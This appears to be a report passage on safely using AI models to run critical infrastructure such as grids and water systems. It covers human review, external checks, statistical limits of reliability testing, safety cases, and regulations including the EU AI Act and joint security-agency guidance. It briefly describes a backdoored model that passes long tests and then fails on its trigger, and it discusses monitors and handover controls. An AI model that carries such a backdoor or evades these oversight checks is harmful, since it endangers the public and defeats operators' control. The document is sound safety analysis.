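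A utility could require human approval only for the actions that could do the most harm. If software can clear 285 routine proposals, reviewing the remaining 15 takes only 75 minutes, at five minutes each. For each of these, the operator should see both the model's reasons and an independent calculation of what the action would do. But nobody would review a dangerous proposal that the software had wrongly classed as routine. The utility could measure how carefully its staff review proposals by occasionally adding an unsafe one that a later check is certain to block.

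The better the model works, the less practice staff get at manual operation. If a control room's 20 operators share 10 takeovers a year, each takes over from the model about once every two years, perhaps in a serious emergency. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*, the joint US and Australian guidance warns that relying too heavily on AI may erode people's skills. Pendleton and colleagues write that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in time or reverse a decision.

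Utilities can maintain these skills by scheduling manual work. One 12-hour shift a month is about 1.6% of operating time, so a utility would lose roughly that share of the model's savings. With five crews, each would still run the system by hand only once every five months. Simulator training could provide practice between those shifts and cover emergencies too dangerous to practise on real equipment. Crews also need to work the manual shifts without the model's forecasts and displays, which could be unavailable in an emergency.

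### How much benefit strict limits remove

Adding a safety margin can make a check reject many safe requests while still approving unsafe ones. In Xia's tests, lowering the permitted voltage by 0.5% made the ordinary check reject 51% of safe requests, while an attacker who knew about the margin still got 71% of unsafe requests approved. A 1% margin rejected every safe request and still let 22% of unsafe ones through. The check that used independent meters rejected 22% of safe requests. All the test requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit, so a smaller share of safe requests would be rejected in ordinary operation.

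A good external check can allow more useful work than a cautious model does. In a smaller test with 23 safe requests, Xia combined the independent check with a simple script that accepted the grid's voltage estimate as correct. Together they allowed 96% of the requested extra power, while the Claude models without the check allowed 68% to 76%. However, the script and check let through 3% to 9% of unsafe requests when the data or records were false. The Claude models let none through when only the data were false, but two of the three made mistakes when the records were false.

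Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the main controller in a Simplex design has only as much freedom as engineers' proofs about the simple controller allow. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, they enlarged the safe region by choosing among several simple controllers as conditions changed.

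The same is true of the tank. If the monitor checks the level every minute and engineers can prove that the valve closes within five minutes, automatic handover has to begin 12 cm below the overflow point. The model can then use 38 cm of the 50 cm margin to store water when electricity is cheap. If engineers can prove only that the valve closes within 15 minutes, handover has to begin 32 cm below the overflow point, and the model can use just 18 cm. A faster valve, or better evidence about the existing one, would let the model use more of the margin to cut electricity costs without making the tank less safe.

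## What testing can prove and what regulators require

Engineers can show that a valve closes within five minutes by closing it a few hundred times. It is much harder to show that a model almost never gives a dangerous command, because a rare failure may not occur during any test of practical length.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

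P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one failure in a million hours, the required failure-free test time T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one installation. If one failure occurred during the test, the tester would need about 4.7 million hours in total, or 540 years.

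This target is not unusually strict. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four reliability levels for equipment in continuous use. The second-lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours, which would take more than 34,000 years to demonstrate this way.

By the same formula, a year without a failure rules out only rates above about three failures a year. A model that fails once a decade on average would pass a one-year trial 90% of the time.

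Testing can support more modest claims. If a utility can accept a forecaster only if it makes bad errors in fewer than one hour in 1,000, about 3,000 hours (four months) without a bad error would be enough. But bad errors tend to cluster in heat waves and cold snaps, so four mild months without one are weaker evidence than 3,000 hours would otherwise be.

### More sites and faster simulations

If 100 utilities ran the same model, they would accumulate 3 million hours in about three and a half years. But the formula treats those hours as independent, and neighbouring utilities share the same weather. If the model fails only in a severe cold snap that reaches the region in one winter out of ten, the trial has about a 70% chance of ending without one. All 100 utilities could then fail together in the next cold snap. Sites in different climates would provide better evidence if they used the same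 version of the model in a similar way.

A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed could cover 3 million hours in 125 days. But the true failure rate has two parts:

total rate = rate in conditions the simulator covers + rate in conditions it leaves out

Simulated hours provide evidence only about failures under conditions the simulator includes. If the conditions it omits cause one failure every five years, the total failure rate is at least 23 per million hours, however long the simulation runs. Errors in the simulator matter too, as Rafy's check on grid commands showed when the lines' real ratings were lower than those in the model.

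### Attackers and updates

The formula also assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the test. An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail and chooses when to use it. A model with a backdoor could run for 3 million hours without a failure and then fail the first time someone used the trigger.

Tests in which people deliberately attack the model are more informative. If 600 attacks all failed, the success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 3/600, or 0.5%. That figure would not apply to an attacker with more skill or time, or one who had studied the defence.

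An update can make earlier evidence obsolete. If a supplier replaces a model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours, and a month without failures rules out only rates above one failure every ten days. Some evidence may carry over after a small change, but someone has to show why it still applies. A change to the model's inputs or surrounding systems can matter just as much, as ECMWF found when it upgraded the analysis that its AI models start from.

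### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It can greatly reduce what has to be proved about the model itself.

Take the water tank with a float switch that cuts power to the pump. The tank overflows only if the model overfills it and the switch fails. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the model gives a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours, and that the switch fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The first claim takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. The second takes about 3,000 successful operations, which the manufacturer can carry out on a test bench. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows less than once in

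1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 hours

The confidence that both claims are true is about 90% instead of 95%, but the evidence takes months to collect instead of centuries.

The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. If a single electrical fault could both cause a model error and disable the switch, and it occurred once every ten years, that fault alone would cause overflows at 11 times the target rate. A safety case therefore has to explain why its layers would not fail together.

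Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure: the time from detecting a problem to containing it, interpretability, resistance to attack, control of supply-chain risks, and incident response. A good safety case would need to cover all five, though they don't present the criteria as one. A safety case for the tank might include the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
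|---|---|---|
| The model works in the conditions this tank will meet | Tests on local data, including storms and pump failures | A new pump or a large new customer |
| A wrong command cannot overflow the tank | Timed valve closures, float-switch tests | A slower valve, or a power fault that affects both layers |
| An outsider cannot falsify the level sensor and flow meters together | Network plans, attacks by testers who know the defences | A new remote connection |
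| The installed model is the one that engineers tested | A signature check | Any update |
| Staff can take over within ten minutes | Timed drills without warning | Fewer staff on shift |
| Staff can work out what went wrong | Logs of inputs, commands and model version | A supplier that withholds its logs |

The last column matters most for a foundation model, because it indicates which evidence to collect again after a change.

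A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Britain's 2009 Nimrod Review examined the loss of a military aircraft and its 14 crew. It found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazards that destroyed it. Appointing an independent reviewer to look for counterexamples would reduce this risk.

### Guidance from nine security agencies

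Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025.

The firmest position in the guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI can produce plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing harm from a dam or a treatment works. They accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decision, but if operators are too busy to check the recommendations, the AI is in effect making the decision.

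To address all three weaknesses, the agencies recommend regular attack tests, monitoring for "drift" as conditions change, and interpretable models where possible. However, they call it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. They also advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. Jolotia and Pareek's comparison of grid solvers with the DC approximation supports that advice.

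Operators should set thresholds at which a system reverts to non-AI control, but the agencies leave the numbers to them. A fictional example about predicting generator failures sets precise targets for the benefits, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no number for false alarms, which need only be rare.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, but its main duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

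The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A system intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate work does not have a safety purpose. Most foundation models that operators have announced, such as demand forecasters and technicians' look-up tools, would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

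The classification of closed-loop control is less clear. A model that schedules pumping to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it might still qualify as high-risk if its failure could flood homes. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway", because an infrastructure system has to meet several conditions at once. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

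For systems that do qualify, the Act covers all three weaknesses:

- Robustness: the system must be resilient to errors and faults, and to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs.
- Transparency: the utility must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the supplier must state the system's accuracy and known limits.
- Oversight: people must be able to override or stop the system, and the design must help them guard against relying on it too much.

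The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical minimum. Suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, because biometrics is the only listed high-risk use that may need an outside assessor.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

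The exemption covers a type of system, not just the units already sold. A private utility could buy a system in 2030 that first went on sale in November 2027, and the new duties would not apply if the design had stayed the same. That gives suppliers a reason to avoid design changes, including ones that would make the system safer. Whether fine-tuning a model counts as a significant change is also open to dispute.

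### Electricity and nuclear regulators, and New York's inventory

Electricity regulators mostly set requirements for the grid rather than for the model. The mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) give operators of the high-voltage grid at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the limits that protect against widespread outages, whatever software contributed to it. NERC's cybersecurity standards control access to important systems and generally require the most critical control centres to test software changes. These rules would limit some attacks on a model, but they were not designed to establish whether it works in unfamiliar conditions or whether anyone can interpret its output.

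Nuclear regulators can apply strict existing rules to AI. British nuclear site licences require safety cases, and US plant operators need approval for changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published non-binding joint principles for AI. They recommend assessing a system by the consequences of its failure and by how much autonomy it has.

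New York's order of 17 September 2026 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. Utilities' first inventories of their AI use were due in mid-November, and they will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, so it covers demand-forecasting models, which most readings of the EU rules do not. Utility Dive reports that the commission's concerns include cyberattacks, "functional brittleness" and lack of transparency, and that it will compare utilities' policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks.

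The reports could also show which utilities depend on the same model, but only if they gave its name and version. The News International mentions only the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

| Rules | Binding? | Weaknesses covered | Measurable threshold for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint security guidance | No | All three | No, operators set their own |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | All three | No, suppliers declare accuracy |
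| NERC standards | Yes | Mainly attacks | No, the limits apply to the grid |
| Joint nuclear principles | No | All three, in general terms | No |
| New York's order | Yes, for disclosure | All three, as stated concerns | No |

### Too weak, or too slow and costly

Pendleton and colleagues think the United States has too few safeguards, and they blame a reflexive opposition to regulation. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to cyberattacks since they began connecting to it in the 1990s. In their view, operators need to build in resilience now, because changing course will become prohibitively expensive once infrastructure depends on AI. Thapa and colleagues complain that existing frameworks offer operators little guidance on old equipment, continuous operation and vendor-controlled models.

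The European Union delayed its rules partly because of the cost. According to the amending regulation, the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and starting on the original date could have raised costs significantly without good reason. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also says the delay is meant to give companies standards they can turn into working procedures. But when operators delay using AI, the public waits longer for any benefits. Rory Christian, the chairman of New York's commission, said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited the state's residents.

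Waiting for standards is reasonable, because a supplier can't easily prove "appropriate" robustness before anyone has defined it. But the delay allows another 16 months of systems onto the market, and many of them may stay exempt as long as their design doesn't change. Cost is a much weaker argument against an inventory like New York's, for which utilities describe systems they already run.

A numerical limit on the model's rate of dangerous failures would be impractical if operators had to prove compliance by testing alone. Regulators could set limits on the surrounding safeguards instead. For example, if staff took over within ten minutes in every one of about 60 unannounced drills, operators could be 95% confident that staff can do so at least 95% of the time, provided the drills resembled real emergencies.
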